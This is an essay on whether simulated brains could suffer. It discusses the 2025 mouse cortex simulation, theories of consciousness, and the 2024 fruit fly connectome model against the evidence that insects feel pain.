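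In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo presented a model of the entire mouse cortex. They built it from the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections and ran it on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Fugaku can perform 442 quadrillion operations a second, about 19,000 times as many as the machine Lehrer saw. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side, told GeekWire that each neuron in the model has hundreds of compartments.

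| | Blue Brain, 2015 | Later rat model | Mouse cortex, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | 0.29 mm³ of one area | Touch cortex without the whisker region | Whole cortex, 86 regions |
| Neurons | 31,000 | 4.2 million | 9 to 10 million |
| Synapses | 37 million | 13.2 billion | 26 billion |
| Synapses per neuron | About 1,200 | About 3,100 | 2,600 to 2,900 |

The mouse model takes up to 32 seconds to compute one second of activity, so a full day on Fugaku could yield as little as 45 simulated minutes. This limits how much experience anyone could produce by running the model, but to a functionalist it doesn't affect whether the model feels anything, since each state still causes the next.

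Arkhipov listed what the model lacks. Its synapses do not change with use, so it cannot learn. It has no neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that adjust the activity of whole populations of neurons, and its sensory input is not very detailed. It also has no body and leaves out everything below the cortex, about 60 million of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons. He warned that such a simulation can run without being a complete or accurate copy of the brain.

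Neuron counts are a poor guide to whether a model could suffer. In the 2000s the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation of 100 billion neurons, more than a human brain contains, but their connections were random and the computer regenerated them whenever it needed them. Rodney Cotterill's CyberChild, a simulated infant from 2003, had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but it had many connected regions and a virtual body whose blood sugar fell if nobody fed it. Sandberg took seriously the possibility that CyberChild could suffer.

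### What the team and an outside critic said

Arkhipov and his Japanese counterpart, Tadashi Yamazaki, have said their model might help explain consciousness. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, the press release announcing the project, lists "understanding cognition and consciousness" among the project's uses, alongside research on Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy. Neither scientist mentions suffering in the release or in GeekWire's report. Yamazaki has confidence in biological detail. In the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), which he edited, he calls the simulation "only the first step".

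According to the blog post *Scientists Built a Working Brain and Now Things Get Complicated* (2025), Arkhipov went further in an interview with Popular Mechanics. He reportedly argued that thoughts, memories and awareness are physical processes, and that no obvious law of nature confines them to carbon-based systems. If the post is accurate, he could not consistently conclude that the mouse model feels nothing merely because it is software.

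The blog also reports the views of Peter Coppola, a neuroscience researcher at Cambridge, who comes closest to stating the crudeness argument. He points out that the model lacks learning and neuromodulation, and warns that it could look convincing without the mechanisms that matter for consciousness. But he also says that science has no reliable way to detect consciousness, even in people. Without one, researchers have trouble finding out which mechanisms consciousness needs, so they cannot be sure that it needs the ones the model lacks.

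Another way to set the issue aside is to point to the purpose of the work. A journalist for a Russian news site writes in Rambler's *Ученые воспроизвели кору головного мозга на компьютере* that the simulation is not an attempt to create artificial consciousness. That fairly describes the team's aim, but it does not bear on whether the model feels.

### Why an unfaithful copy might still feel

Functionalists believe that a sufficiently faithful copy of a mouse brain would feel what the mouse feels. This leaves open the possibility that a cruder copy would feel something too, depending on which features of the brain it gets wrong. To show that a crude model feels nothing, researchers would have to identify a feature that feeling requires and the model lacks.

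Anyone who argues that a model is too crude to suffer has to identify a feature that suffering requires and show that the model lacks it. Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance doesn't establish that suffering requires any such feature, because it applies only to systems that share the same organisation.

Creatures that feel also differ from one another in how their brains are organised. No two mice have the same wiring. A mouse brain has less than a thousandth as many neurons as a human brain and would be a very poor copy of one, yet mice feel pain. A model that fails to reproduce a particular mouse's experience might therefore have some other experience. To show that the model doesn't suffer, the modeller has to rule out every kind of suffering, which is much harder than showing that the copy is inaccurate.

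At the 2007 workshop, most participants expected a human emulation to need levels 4 to 6 of the Roadmap's scale, and the neurons in the rat and mouse models are already at level 5. An advocate of uploading who thinks level 5 neurons would be good enough for an uploaded person cannot consistently call the same kind of neuron too crude for a mouse. The advocate can still point to the models' missing regions, missing chemistry or guessed wiring, because a finished emulation would have all of these right.

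Used this way, the argument passes the test, but it will stop holding as the models improve. Arkhipov's group plans to model the whole mouse brain and eventually human brains. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation of a macaque's brain, with its 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku, though making it biologically realistic would take far more data. He also said that modellers could already try out rough versions of the missing mechanisms. Anyone who relies on the models' crudeness should therefore be able to say which addition would change their mind, so that they don't keep relying on the argument after it has stopped being true.

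### How much detail a mind needs

Theories of consciousness differ over grain, and so they disagree about which omissions are important.

Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene later developed, implies that consciousness needs only coarse organisation. In the theory, many specialised brain processes work unconsciously and in parallel, and compete for a workspace with limited capacity. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to all of them at once, for memory, planning, speech and action, and this broadcast makes the information conscious. Dehaene and his colleagues look for a signature they call ignition, in which a stimulus that crosses a threshold sets off strong, lasting activity across distant parts of the brain.

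On this theory, the 2015 block of rat cortex has no experience, because it represents a fragment of one region and has no distant specialised systems to receive a broadcast. The mouse cortex is harder to dismiss, since its 86 interconnected regions could provide the long-range connections that a workspace uses. It mostly lacks something to broadcast. The team's published animation shows the cortex at rest, and Arkhipov says that its sensory input is not very detailed. Modellers could test for ignition by gradually strengthening a signal to the simulated visual cortex and watching whether activity in the other regions suddenly jumped.

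If broadcasting is all that experience requires, even a model with very simple neurons could have experiences, and adding detail to the neurons would make no difference by itself. Dehaene and his colleagues have built small simulations that ignite, and they have not claimed that these feel anything. Someone who takes the theory literally must either accept that a small program might be conscious or add a requirement, such as minimum complexity. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively suggested that significant consciousness needs significant complexity, but a cortex of ten million neurons might meet that requirement.

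Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum proposed a theory in 2020 that depends on much finer detail. Large pyramidal neurons in layer 5 of the cortex receive signals from the senses near the cell body and signals from other parts of the cortex at the far end of a long branch. Aru and his colleagues argue that conscious processing requires these cells to combine the two. Suzuki and Larkum stimulated the far end of the branch in mice. The signal reached the cell body when the mice were awake, but anaesthetics largely blocked it. The link between the branch and the cell body seems to depend on receptors for neuromodulators and on input from the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex.

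A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron could not meet this requirement because it has no branches to carry a signal along. The rat and mouse neurons have branches, but they still fall short on this theory, since the mouse model has neither neuromodulators nor a thalamus. Both theories therefore find the same simulation too crude, one because it lacks chemistry and the other because it lacks input. Both give some reassurance about the current model, but they disagree about which improvement would remove that reassurance.

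Researchers cannot settle the disagreement by checking how well a model performs. Linssen and Koene mention a model of the mouse's visual cortex with a detailed version and a simplified one. Yazan Billeh and colleagues, who published it in 2020, gave both versions the same wiring and found similar patterns of firing rates. The simplified version may be enough for studying firing rates, but someone who thinks that consciousness depends on events inside a neuron's branches will still see an important difference between the two.

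There is no obvious place to draw a line within the single neuron either. Linssen and Koene explain that modellers often begin with thousands of compartments per cell and merge them to save computing time. The error grows gradually as the number of compartments falls, and modellers have no established rule for how many are enough.

### The case for isolated cortex

The cortical models' lack of a body is a better reason to think they cannot suffer than the crudeness of their neurons, which is a weak reason. Functionalists define pain by its causes and effects, such as injury and withdrawal. For a slab of simulated cortex with no body, nothing counts as an injury, and the slab cannot withdraw from anything. If no state in the slab plays the role of pain, a functionalist has no reason to say it is in pain.

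Research on how the brain makes experiences pleasant or unpleasant supports this argument. Much of what neuroscientists know about pleasure, fear and drives such as hunger concerns structures below the cortex, including the brainstem, the hypothalamus and the amygdala. The midbrain theory that Barron and Klein extended to insects also places basic experience below the cortex, so on that theory the mouse simulation leaves out the part of the brain that matters most for experience.

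Metzinger, who fears artificial suffering more than most, also gives modellers a way to make this argument. In 2021 he argued that a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states with negative value, and experiences those states as its own without being able to recognise them as mere representations. If engineers can reliably prevent any one of these conditions, in his view, the system cannot suffer. An isolated cortex, with no body to represent and no drives to frustrate, plausibly lacks at least the self-model and the negative states.

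To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes disconnect a damaged hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leave it in place with its blood supply. In 2025 Michele Colombo and colleagues reported that the disconnected cortex of such patients produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while the patients were awake. This suggests that cortex without its usual connections has little or no experience, although the patients cannot report whether there is any experience in the disconnected half.

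That comparison holds less well for a model in which the programmers replace the missing signals. The later rat model includes substitute signals so that the tissue will not behave like a disconnected slab. The cortex also plays some part in valence. Damage to one of its regions, the anterior cingulate cortex, can leave people able to feel pain but less bothered by it. A model of the whole mouse cortex includes that region, but a region that helps make pain unpleasant in a living mouse may not do so in a model that receives no signal of injury.

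This seems to be the modellers' strongest defence. It attributes the absence of suffering to something the model lacks, and it passes the consistency test because a finished emulation would have a body and a complete brain. But it depends on current knowledge of where valence comes from, and the model could have a basis for suffering that is not yet known. Still, Sandberg's principle of assuming the most allows for countervailing evidence, and a missing midbrain is more specific evidence than the general claim that the model is crude.

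The defence covers only isolated tissue. CyberChild had far cruder neurons than the mouse cortex simulation, but it had a body, a need for food and a way to seek it. The defence therefore fits CyberChild less well than it fits the mouse cortex simulation, even though the latter had thousands of times as many neurons.

### Defects that change experience

Losing brain tissue or sensory input can cause pain, although arguments from crudeness assume that leaving things out of a brain removes experience. General anaesthesia does remove experience, but a stroke in the thalamus can leave someone with severe, lasting pain in a healthy part of the body. Many people who lose a limb feel pain where the limb used to be, even though their brains receive less information than before. The possibility that such losses cause suffering underlies Metzinger's comparison of the first conscious machines to infants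 with engineered deficits.

The philosopher Roman Krzanowski and the psychiatrist Jacob Krzanowski argue in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (2023) that a perfect copy of a human brain would have a propensity for mental disorder, even if the person copied was healthy. They assume that all mental functions are functions of the brain, that human brains have this propensity, and that a whole brain emulation replicates all the brain's functions. They point out that 21 per cent of American adults had a mental illness in 2020.

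The argument is valid, but it helps an opponent of crude models less than the paper's title suggests. The Krzanowskis exclude partial emulations and animal brains, and the disorder they describe comes from copying a brain too accurately. They also mention flaws that engineers introduce during construction, a second source of disorder that matters more for early emulations, but they don't pursue it.

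Linssen and Koene suggest that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could make people more prone to mental disorders, or create classes of disorder that do not exist in nature. They also think running someone for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage the model, and that the company responsible should be liable. They want minimum fidelity standards, comparable to human rights, and tests of memory, reasoning and movement to check whether a copy performs like the original.

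They give two examples of errors that might cause such harm. Software that traces neurons in images sometimes misses synapses, which could erase or distort memories. Programmers must also choose the time step between calculations. If it is too long, the simulated neurons start to fire in synchrony for no biological reason, an effect that fades as the step gets shorter.

Errors like these would not necessarily make an emulation suffer. Widespread synchrony is typical of epileptic seizures, which often involve loss of consciousness, and Sandberg treats seizure-like activity in a model as a sign that consciousness is probably absent. A missing memory might not distress an animal that never notices the gap. Nobody has a method for predicting which errors would eliminate experience, which would leave it unchanged and which would make it worse.

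Linssen and Koene, who advocate uploading, describe a low-fidelity emulation of a person as someone with an impairment, who could be harmed and might have a claim to compensation. Their proposal suggests that advocates already assume a poor copy of a human brain can be a subject, though a damaged one. Advocates therefore need a reason to think a poor copy of a mouse brain is not a subject at all. Poor fidelity alone would not be enough, but they could argue that the human copy would still be a whole brain, while today's mouse model is only a cortex.

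The tests Linssen and Koene propose would give animal modellers little help. A human emulation could report its distress, and they imagine one asking its operator to end the simulation. An emulated mouse could show distress only through its behaviour, and might do so if it had a body. The present model of mouse cortex has no behaviour to observe.

Some modellers also want to introduce defects on purpose. Arkhipov's team hopes to simulate Alzheimer's disease and epilepsy in the mouse cortex to see how the damage spreads, and other researchers hope to use similar models to study depression and schizophrenia. A disease model is unlikely to hurt anyone in isolated cortex, but in a whole mouse brain with working valence systems, building a model that captured the causes of depression would mean trying to reproduce the state that people fear an emulation might suffer by accident.

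People who feel pain after a stroke or amputation still have working valence systems. Their cases give little reason to worry that the 2025 simulation suffers, but much more reason to worry about a later model that has a midbrain and a body with faulty connections between them. The risk need not rise steadily as models improve. It could be greatest shortly before a model becomes faithful, when it has the parts that make suffering possible but lacks some of those that keep a healthy animal comfortable.

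### Whether a mind can exist by degrees

Some people might grant that a crude model has experience, but only a little. Bostrom made this idea precise in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), where he asks how many experiences occur when two brains are in identical states. He thinks there are two, because if there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, which he finds implausible.

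He then assumes that a suitable program would be conscious and imagines running it on an unreliable computer. An ordinary AND gate, one of the basic parts of a processor, outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. In the unreliable computer, it gives the right output with probability 0.99. The program usually goes wrong, but with enough luck every gate gives the right output, and the machine passes through exactly the states that a reliable computer would have.

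The luck required is enormous. The probability that 1,000 such operations all come out right is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004, or about 1 in 23,000,

and a mind would take vastly more than 1,000 operations. Bostrom needs the case to be possible, not likely. He considers a series of computers, from perfectly reliable ones to ones whose parts produce random outputs, and looks only at runs in which every step happens to be correct. The reliable computer runs the program and has the experience. The random one only imitates the program by chance, so it has none. He finds it implausible that a tiny change in reliability somewhere along the series would switch the whole experience off. The character of the experience cannot fade either, because every machine in the series goes through the same steps. What changes, he concludes, is the amount. A computer in the middle might produce 0.85 of a mind.

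He admits that this is puzzling, and considers the alternative that it is indeterminate whether such a machine runs the program. He thinks fractions would still be useful for making the idea of a mind more precise.

None of this shows that a crude model of a mouse has a fraction of a mouse's experience, because Bostrom's computers differ in how reliably they run a complete mind, while Fugaku very reliably runs an incomplete one. A closer comparison comes from another part of his paper, where he divides a circuit piece by piece into two parallel copies. He argues that a duplicated section produces its own fragment of experience only if the same section would produce experience when running alone. A single logic gate is far too simple to do that, but he does not say how large a section would have to be, so the question about isolated cortex remains open.

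Someone could still apply the form of his argument to a complete emulation of a mouse, removing one synapse at a time until nothing is left. It seems implausible that any single synapse makes the difference between a feeling mouse and an unfeeling one. But removing synapses also changes the network's behaviour, and that change can be sudden. Blue Brain's simulated block of rat cortex switched abruptly between two kinds of activity when its makers slightly changed the calcium level. If experience depends on a pattern of activity such as ignition, it could vanish just as abruptly.

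If experience comes in fractions, a model's crudeness reduces the pain it might feel but is no reason to dismiss that pain. Suppose a model has one hundredth of the experience of a mouse in pain. A million runs would then contain as much pain as 10,000 mice. If there were instead a 1 per cent chance that the model feels as much as a real mouse, a million identical runs would probably contain no pain but might contain as much as a million mice. The expected amount is the same in both cases, but a laboratory that accepted the fractional view could no longer hope that its model feels nothing.

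## The 2024 fruit fly brain model and the evidence on insect pain

Unlike the mouse cortex simulation, which has detailed neurons and estimated wiring, the fruit fly brain model combines some of the simplest neurons that modellers use with connections taken from a map of a real fly's brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* to study how flies respond to tastes and touch. The paper does not discuss whether the model could feel anything. Philip Shiu has since joined Eon Systems, a company that connected the model to a virtual body.

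The evidence that living flies feel pain is stronger than the evidence that worms do. Advocates of uploading who dismissed concerns about OpenWorm because they doubted that worms feel pain therefore cannot dismiss a simulated fly as easily. Whether the simulated fly could feel pain depends largely on whether the model contains the features that make people think living flies do.

### From wiring diagram to running model

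The model's wiring comes from FlyWire, a connectome of an adult *Drosophila melanogaster*. Microscopists imaged the brain in 7,050 slices, each 40 nanometres thick, taking about seven minutes per slice. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) describes how the FlyWire team traced and proofread the neurons of the central brain and both optic lobes. Software located the synapses and predicted which chemical transmitter each neuron releases. Shiu and colleagues used a version of this connectome with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

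Shiu and colleagues set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses. If one neuron makes 100 synapses onto another, its spikes have ten times the effect of spikes from a neuron that makes ten. In the model, neurons that probably release acetylcholine excite their targets, and neurons that probably release GABA or glutamate inhibit them. Glutamate can excite or inhibit neurons in flies, and nobody can yet tell which it does across the whole brain. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory, the model no longer reproduced the way bitter tastes suppress feeding. They also treated neurons that release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, about 7 per cent of the total, as excitatory.

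Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that obeys the same two equations:

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T and dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage, V_rest is its resting value of −52 millivolts (mV), and g is the combined influence of incoming signals, also in mV. When an upstream neuron fires, g changes after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. It rises by 0.275 mV for each synapse between the two neurons if the connection is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. The voltage moves towards V_rest + g with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, while g fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron fires, returns to −52 mV and cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

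Suppose a resting neuron receives one spike through 100 excitatory synapses. Its g jumps by 100 × 0.275 = 27.5 mV. Because g fades faster than the voltage can follow, the voltage peaks after about nine milliseconds at only 4.3 mV above rest, about 16 per cent of the jump in g. The neuron needs 7 mV to fire. If two such spikes arrive together, g jumps by 55 mV, which would carry the voltage to 8.7 mV above rest, so the neuron fires after about four milliseconds. If an inhibitory neuron with 50 synapses fires at the same moment as those two spikes, g jumps by only 41.25 mV, the voltage peaks at 6.5 mV above rest, and the neuron does not fire.

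Shiu and colleagues tuned only one value, the 0.275 mV. They chose it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second would drive one feeding motor neuron to about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. They took the other values from earlier models and recordings.

The model's synapses have fixed strengths, so it cannot store information about past activity in its connections. Its neurons also have a baseline firing rate of zero, so none of them fire until someone stimulates the model.

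### Taste and grooming

In each experiment, Shiu and colleagues made a chosen set of sensory neurons fire at random moments, at a fixed average rate, and recorded which other neurons responded. They ran each experiment 30 times, simulating one second each time.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the mouthpart it feeds with. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the head made MN9 fire, more strongly on the opposite side, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food. MN9 responded in every simulation with the real connection strengths but in only one of 100 with the strengths shuffled. The wiring therefore accounts for the result, whereas a trained network produced the walking in Tuthill and colleagues' hybrid of worm wiring and a fly body.

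In a larger test, the researchers stimulated 106 types of neuron in the model, one at a time, and used light to switch on the same types in living flies. At 50 spikes a second, the model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did in the flies. Four of the 95 types that it predicted would have no effect also produced some extension.

Earlier researchers had thought that a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e attracted flies to low concentrations of salt. The model instead predicted that these neurons would inhibit MN9, though not enough to stop it responding to strong sugar. When the researchers activated the neurons in living flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often in response to a weak sugar solution but still responded to a strong one. Activating bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both.

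Flies groom their antennae when touch-sensitive neurons at the base detect movement. The model identified the main cell types that earlier experiments had linked to grooming, using only these neurons and the brain's output neurons as its starting point. It also predicted that one group of touch neurons, with 103 synapses onto a key cell, would activate it strongly, while another group would barely activate it despite having 78. Recordings from living flies confirmed both predictions. In the model, three inhibitory neurons seem to explain the difference, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in a fly.

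### What the 91 per cent counts

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 per cent agreed, a figure Eon Systems later cited. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* includes a claim that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That number matches the test of 106 neuron types, in which 101 predictions were right.

A high score is easier to get here because 92 of those 106 types do not move the proboscis. Predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87 per cent of them. It is more impressive that the model found ten of the 14 types that did move it. Shiu and colleagues recognise the problem and report that accuracy falls to 84 per cent without this test.

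The 91 per cent score covers mostly yes-or-no predictions about two well-studied circuits, not the fly's brain activity or behaviour as a whole. Shiu and colleagues warn that the model's absolute firing rates are probably wrong. They expect it to do badly where circuits depend on background inhibition, because an inhibitory signal has no effect on a neuron that is already silent, and where neurons communicate by slower chemical signals. The model missed the role of a cell type called Usnea, which strongly affects feeding in flies. When the researchers blocked these cells from processing neuropeptides (small proteins that act as chemical signals), the flies fed as if the cells had been silenced.

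### The evidence that flies feel pain

Nociception, the detection and avoidance of harmful stimuli, can happen without pain. In *Can insects feel pain?* (2022), Gibbons, Crump and colleagues looked for evidence of pain in six orders of insects, using the eight criteria that Birch's team proposed in 2021. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight, as did adult cockroaches and termites. Under the framework, meeting five or more counts as "strong evidence".

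Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) report in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* that adult flies meet all four neural criteria: they have nociceptors, brain regions that combine information from different senses, pathways connecting the two, and chemical systems that alter their response to harm. Flies also learn to avoid harmful stimuli and trade off harm against reward. The evidence does not establish that they flexibly protect injured body parts or seek painkillers when hurt.

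Experiments have since traced part of the neural pathway. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila* (2025) reports that, of the sensory neurons tested, only one class, in the abdomen, made adult flies both escape rapidly and keep avoiding the place where the researchers had activated the neurons. These neurons respond to heat above 40°C and connect most strongly to neurons that run up to the brain. Two types of those ascending neurons drive the rapid escape, and a third supports the lasting avoidance.

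The brain also changes how flies respond. According to an article from the Chittka Lab at Queen Mary University of London, hungry flies jump away from extreme heat less often than well-fed ones. Headless flies still jump, but hunger no longer affects how often. So a fly can escape heat without its brain but apparently needs it to weigh the heat against hunger.

Oikawa and colleagues (2023) found a pathway that fly larvae's brains use to dampen nociception, which relies on a neuropeptide similar to one found in mammals. Neuroscience News reports that researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, traced the suppression of heat responses in adult flies to one neuron on each side of the brain.

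Drugs provide more evidence, but it is harder to interpret. Jang, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Drosophila pain sensitization and modulation unveiled by a novel pain model*, gave flies' nociceptors the human receptor for capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot. Flies that sipped capsaicin ran about and rubbed and pulled at their mouthparts. Flies reared on food containing capsaicin starved to death, but anti-inflammatory painkillers and gabapentin reduced the death rate. The researchers treated starvation as a measure of pain. But the drugs could have saved flies by weakening the signals that made them reject the food, whether or not those signals felt like anything.

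In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) point out a similar problem with local anaesthetics, which also affect how insects move and learn. They find better evidence in the effects of drugs for anxiety and depression. One anti-anxiety compound makes fruit flies less inclined to avoid light. They regard this as a possible sign of some subjective experience but not as direct evidence of pain.

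In April 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers issued the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. The signatories see at least a realistic possibility that insects are conscious, and think it irresponsible to ignore that possibility when making decisions that affect insects. The declaration shows that the possibility now has support well beyond the few laboratories that study insect pain. The signatories do not claim that insects are conscious, and an animal could be conscious without feeling pain.

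### Why the checklist does not settle the matter

"Strong evidence" is less decisive than it sounds. Fischer and colleagues, who defend the framework, stress that an animal can meet five criteria without being more likely than not to be sentient. Unconscious people have nociceptors connected to integrative brain regions. Rats with their higher brain centres surgically disconnected still protect injured body parts, and cats in that condition can learn simple associations. If these people and animals feel nothing, meeting several of the criteria does not require sentience.

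Their argument for the threshold is based on policy. They calculate that when the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds in 1970, the evidence on birds met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence. Flies now score better than birds did then. This supports giving flies some protection, if protecting birds was right, but the law's treatment of birds is not evidence of what flies feel.

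*Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, a 2024 study, added a fifth criterion for pain to the four that bees, wasps and ants had already met. The researchers accept that nobody can currently be certain whether a behaviour involves the unpleasant feeling of pain, in bees or in vertebrates. The same uncertainty applies to mice, so anyone who accepts mouse pain on the basis of behaviour and anatomy needs a further reason to reject the same kind of evidence from flies.

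In *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021), Brian Key, Oressia Zalucki and Deborah Brown argue that a brain feels a stimulus only if it monitors its own processing of that stimulus, using circuits that predict the activity of other circuits. They conclude that the fly's brain lacks the necessary connections. They discuss the best candidate, the fan-shaped body, which is part of the central complex that Barron and Klein consider important for insect experience. Electric shocks to a fly's legs activate neurons there. Flies avoid shocks less when experimenters inhibit some of these neurons, and stimulating the neurons directly is enough to cause avoidance.

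Functionalists can accept this argument, as they can Barron and Klein's, and apply it to a faithful copy of the fly. But scientists agree little on what feeling requires, and the argument depends on its claim that self-monitoring is necessary. Its claim about missing connections is easier to check now that researchers have a map of the whole brain.

Other evidence against insect pain is weak. *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees* (Groening, Venini and Srinivasan, 2017) reports an experiment in which injured bees could choose between plain sugar solution and sugar solution with morphine, and showed no greater preference for the morphine than healthy bees did. Crump and colleagues reply that insects have no opioid receptors, and that bees drinking from two feeders at once might not learn which one brought relief. Entomologists have also noted since the 1980s that some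 insects keep using an injured leg. But soldiers sometimes fight on with serious wounds, so failing to react on one occasion does not show that an animal can never feel pain.

*The case for insect consciousness*, a philosopher's article in Asterisk, calls the evidence for insect pain "uncomfortably strong". That seems fair in the sense that the evidence has become hard to dismiss, but a reasonable person could still think that flies probably feel nothing.

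### What the model keeps and leaves out

The criteria were designed for animals, and the model can be judged against them only by whether it has the function each criterion describes.

| Criterion | Adult flies | The 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Met | Those in the abdomen lie outside the mapped brain |
| Integrative brain regions | Met | Wiring present, with simplified neurons |
| Pathways from nociceptors to those regions | Met | At most the part inside the brain |
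| Chemical control of responses to harm | Met | No neuropeptides or slow modulation |
| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Met | Bitter taste suppresses feeding, but hunger has no effect |
| Flexible protection of injuries | Not established | No body to protect |
| Learning from harm | Met | None, because connection strengths are fixed |
| Preference for painkillers when injured | Not established | Cannot arise |

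The model does best on integrative regions. It includes wiring from the central complex and from the mushroom bodies, where flies store learned associations. But it uses very little of this wiring at a time. Strong stimulation of the sugar neurons activated 455 of the 127,400 neurons, less than 0.4 per cent.

The model's simplification of dopamine is more serious than the 7 per cent figure suggests. In living flies, dopamine neurons signal reward and punishment, and their signals change synapses in the mushroom bodies. In the model, a dopamine neuron has the right connections, but it only makes its targets more likely to fire for some tens of milliseconds, so it lacks the function that makes it relevant to pain.

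The conflict between bitter and sweet is the nearest thing in the model to a trade-off. A bitter signal reduces the response to sugar, and enough of it stops the response. But the balance is fixed, and the framework requires flexible choices that draw on a common scale of value. Crump and colleagues describe such choices in bumblebees, which put up with painful levels of heat to reach sugar water and relied on their memories of both. The model's balancing of bitter and sweet is closer to the five-neuron circuit that could explain how worms respond to octanol.

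Whether the model can have lasting internal states is harder to judge. It has no hunger, and a signal's effect on a single neuron fades within a fraction of a second. But neurons that excite one another in a loop could keep a pattern of activity going for longer, and a similar integrate-and-fire model has reproduced the ring of cells that tracks which way a fly is facing. The equations therefore allow some persistence, but none of the taste or grooming experiments shows anything like the lasting avoidance that follows noxious heat in a living fly.

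### What a functionalist may infer

Functionalists who think flies feel pain think so because flies have a state with the causes and effects of pain. Heat or injury causes it, hunger can weaken it, and it makes the fly escape and stay away afterwards. No state in the published simulations had those causes, because nobody stimulated a pathway that signals injury. The model also cannot produce most of the effects. A functionalist can therefore conclude that these simulations very probably involved no pain, even if living flies do feel it.

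The conclusion depends partly on which neurons the researchers chose to stimulate. The brain map includes the upper ends of neurons that ascend from the body, so someone could activate those that carry heat signals and see whether the activity reached the fan-shaped body. Activating them would give the model something like the fly's pathway from nociceptors to the brain. The model still could not learn from the signal or dampen it, and unconscious people also have such pathways.

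The model includes almost every neuron in the fly's brain, connected as in the original. But functional organisation, in Chalmers's sense, also includes the states each part can be in and the rules by which those states change. The model replaces these with one voltage rule for every cell, so organisational invariance gives no reason to think it has a fly's experiences.

Some looser forms of functionalism count any state that makes a system stop approaching something as unpleasant. By that standard, the model's response to bitterness would be unpleasant, but so would the response of a circuit with only a few neurons. Most functionalists would require more than that for pain.

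Estimates for living flies don't carry over directly to the model. In a discussion of *Short research summary*, an online account of the Gibbons review, a commenter recalls that in 2017 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy gave fruit flies a 10 or 25 per cent chance of being conscious. Someone who accepted 25 per cent would have to reduce it considerably for a model that lacks most of the functions behind the estimate. But doubt about whether flies themselves are conscious is a weaker reason to set aside the risk than doubt about worms. Meghan Barrett, who co-wrote the review, says in the same discussion that nematodes lack the integrative brain regions that all adult insects have, though others say worms have them too.

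The functions missing from the model are a better reason to set aside the worry about suffering than the claim that flies feel nothing. Like the case for isolated cortex, this reason passes the consistency test, but it will weaken as modellers add learning, chemical modulation and a body.

### Collins's proposal for emulated insects

Several years before the Shiu model, Logan Collins, then at the University of Colorado, proposed insect emulation as a step towards emulating people. He made the proposal in a 2018 preprint, *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, which he later revised to cover research from 2019. He thought insect emulation was achievable within 20 years and hoped that a virtual insect would persuade funders and policymakers that human emulation was not too ambitious to support.

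Unlike most people who have proposed such a project, he wrote that a biologically accurate emulation that reproduced an insect's behaviour "may very well exhibit some form of consciousness." He saw insect emulation as an early chance to write ethical guidelines for emulated minds, and worried that people would later find it too easy to dismiss a human emulation and subject it to painful experiments. He still considered both insect and human emulation worthwhile.

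Collins supported the possibility with integrated information theory, which he took to imply that systems processing information in the same way have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Giulio Tononi, who created the theory, and his colleagues reject that view, because under the theory two systems can perform the same function while only one is conscious. Collins mentions brain-like silicon chips, and under the theory a chip whose physical parts were connected like a fly's neurons might be conscious, but a program running on an ordinary computer would not be. Collins could have reached his conclusion more directly from functionalism.

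Collins's remark does not apply straightforwardly to the 2024 Shiu model either. He judged integrate-and-fire neurons "almost certainly too far simplified" for a realistic emulation. He wanted neurons with branches, synapses that change with use, and chemical signalling, along with a simulated body and hormones. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* (Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier fly model that he discusses, which had 20,089 neurons and about a million estimated synapses. The Shiu model has far more of both, and its synapses come from direct images, but it still uses integrate-and-fire neurons.

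Some of what he asked for doesn't require better simulated neurons. Collins describes a 2017 model of part of the honeybee's smell pathway, by MaBouDi and colleagues, that used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons but added synapses that changed with experience and a simulated effect of octopamine. With those additions, the model learned to tell odours apart. Modellers could try similar additions in a whole fly brain, and learning from harm is one of the six criteria that living flies meet.

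## Eon Systems' 2026 claim to have uploaded a fly

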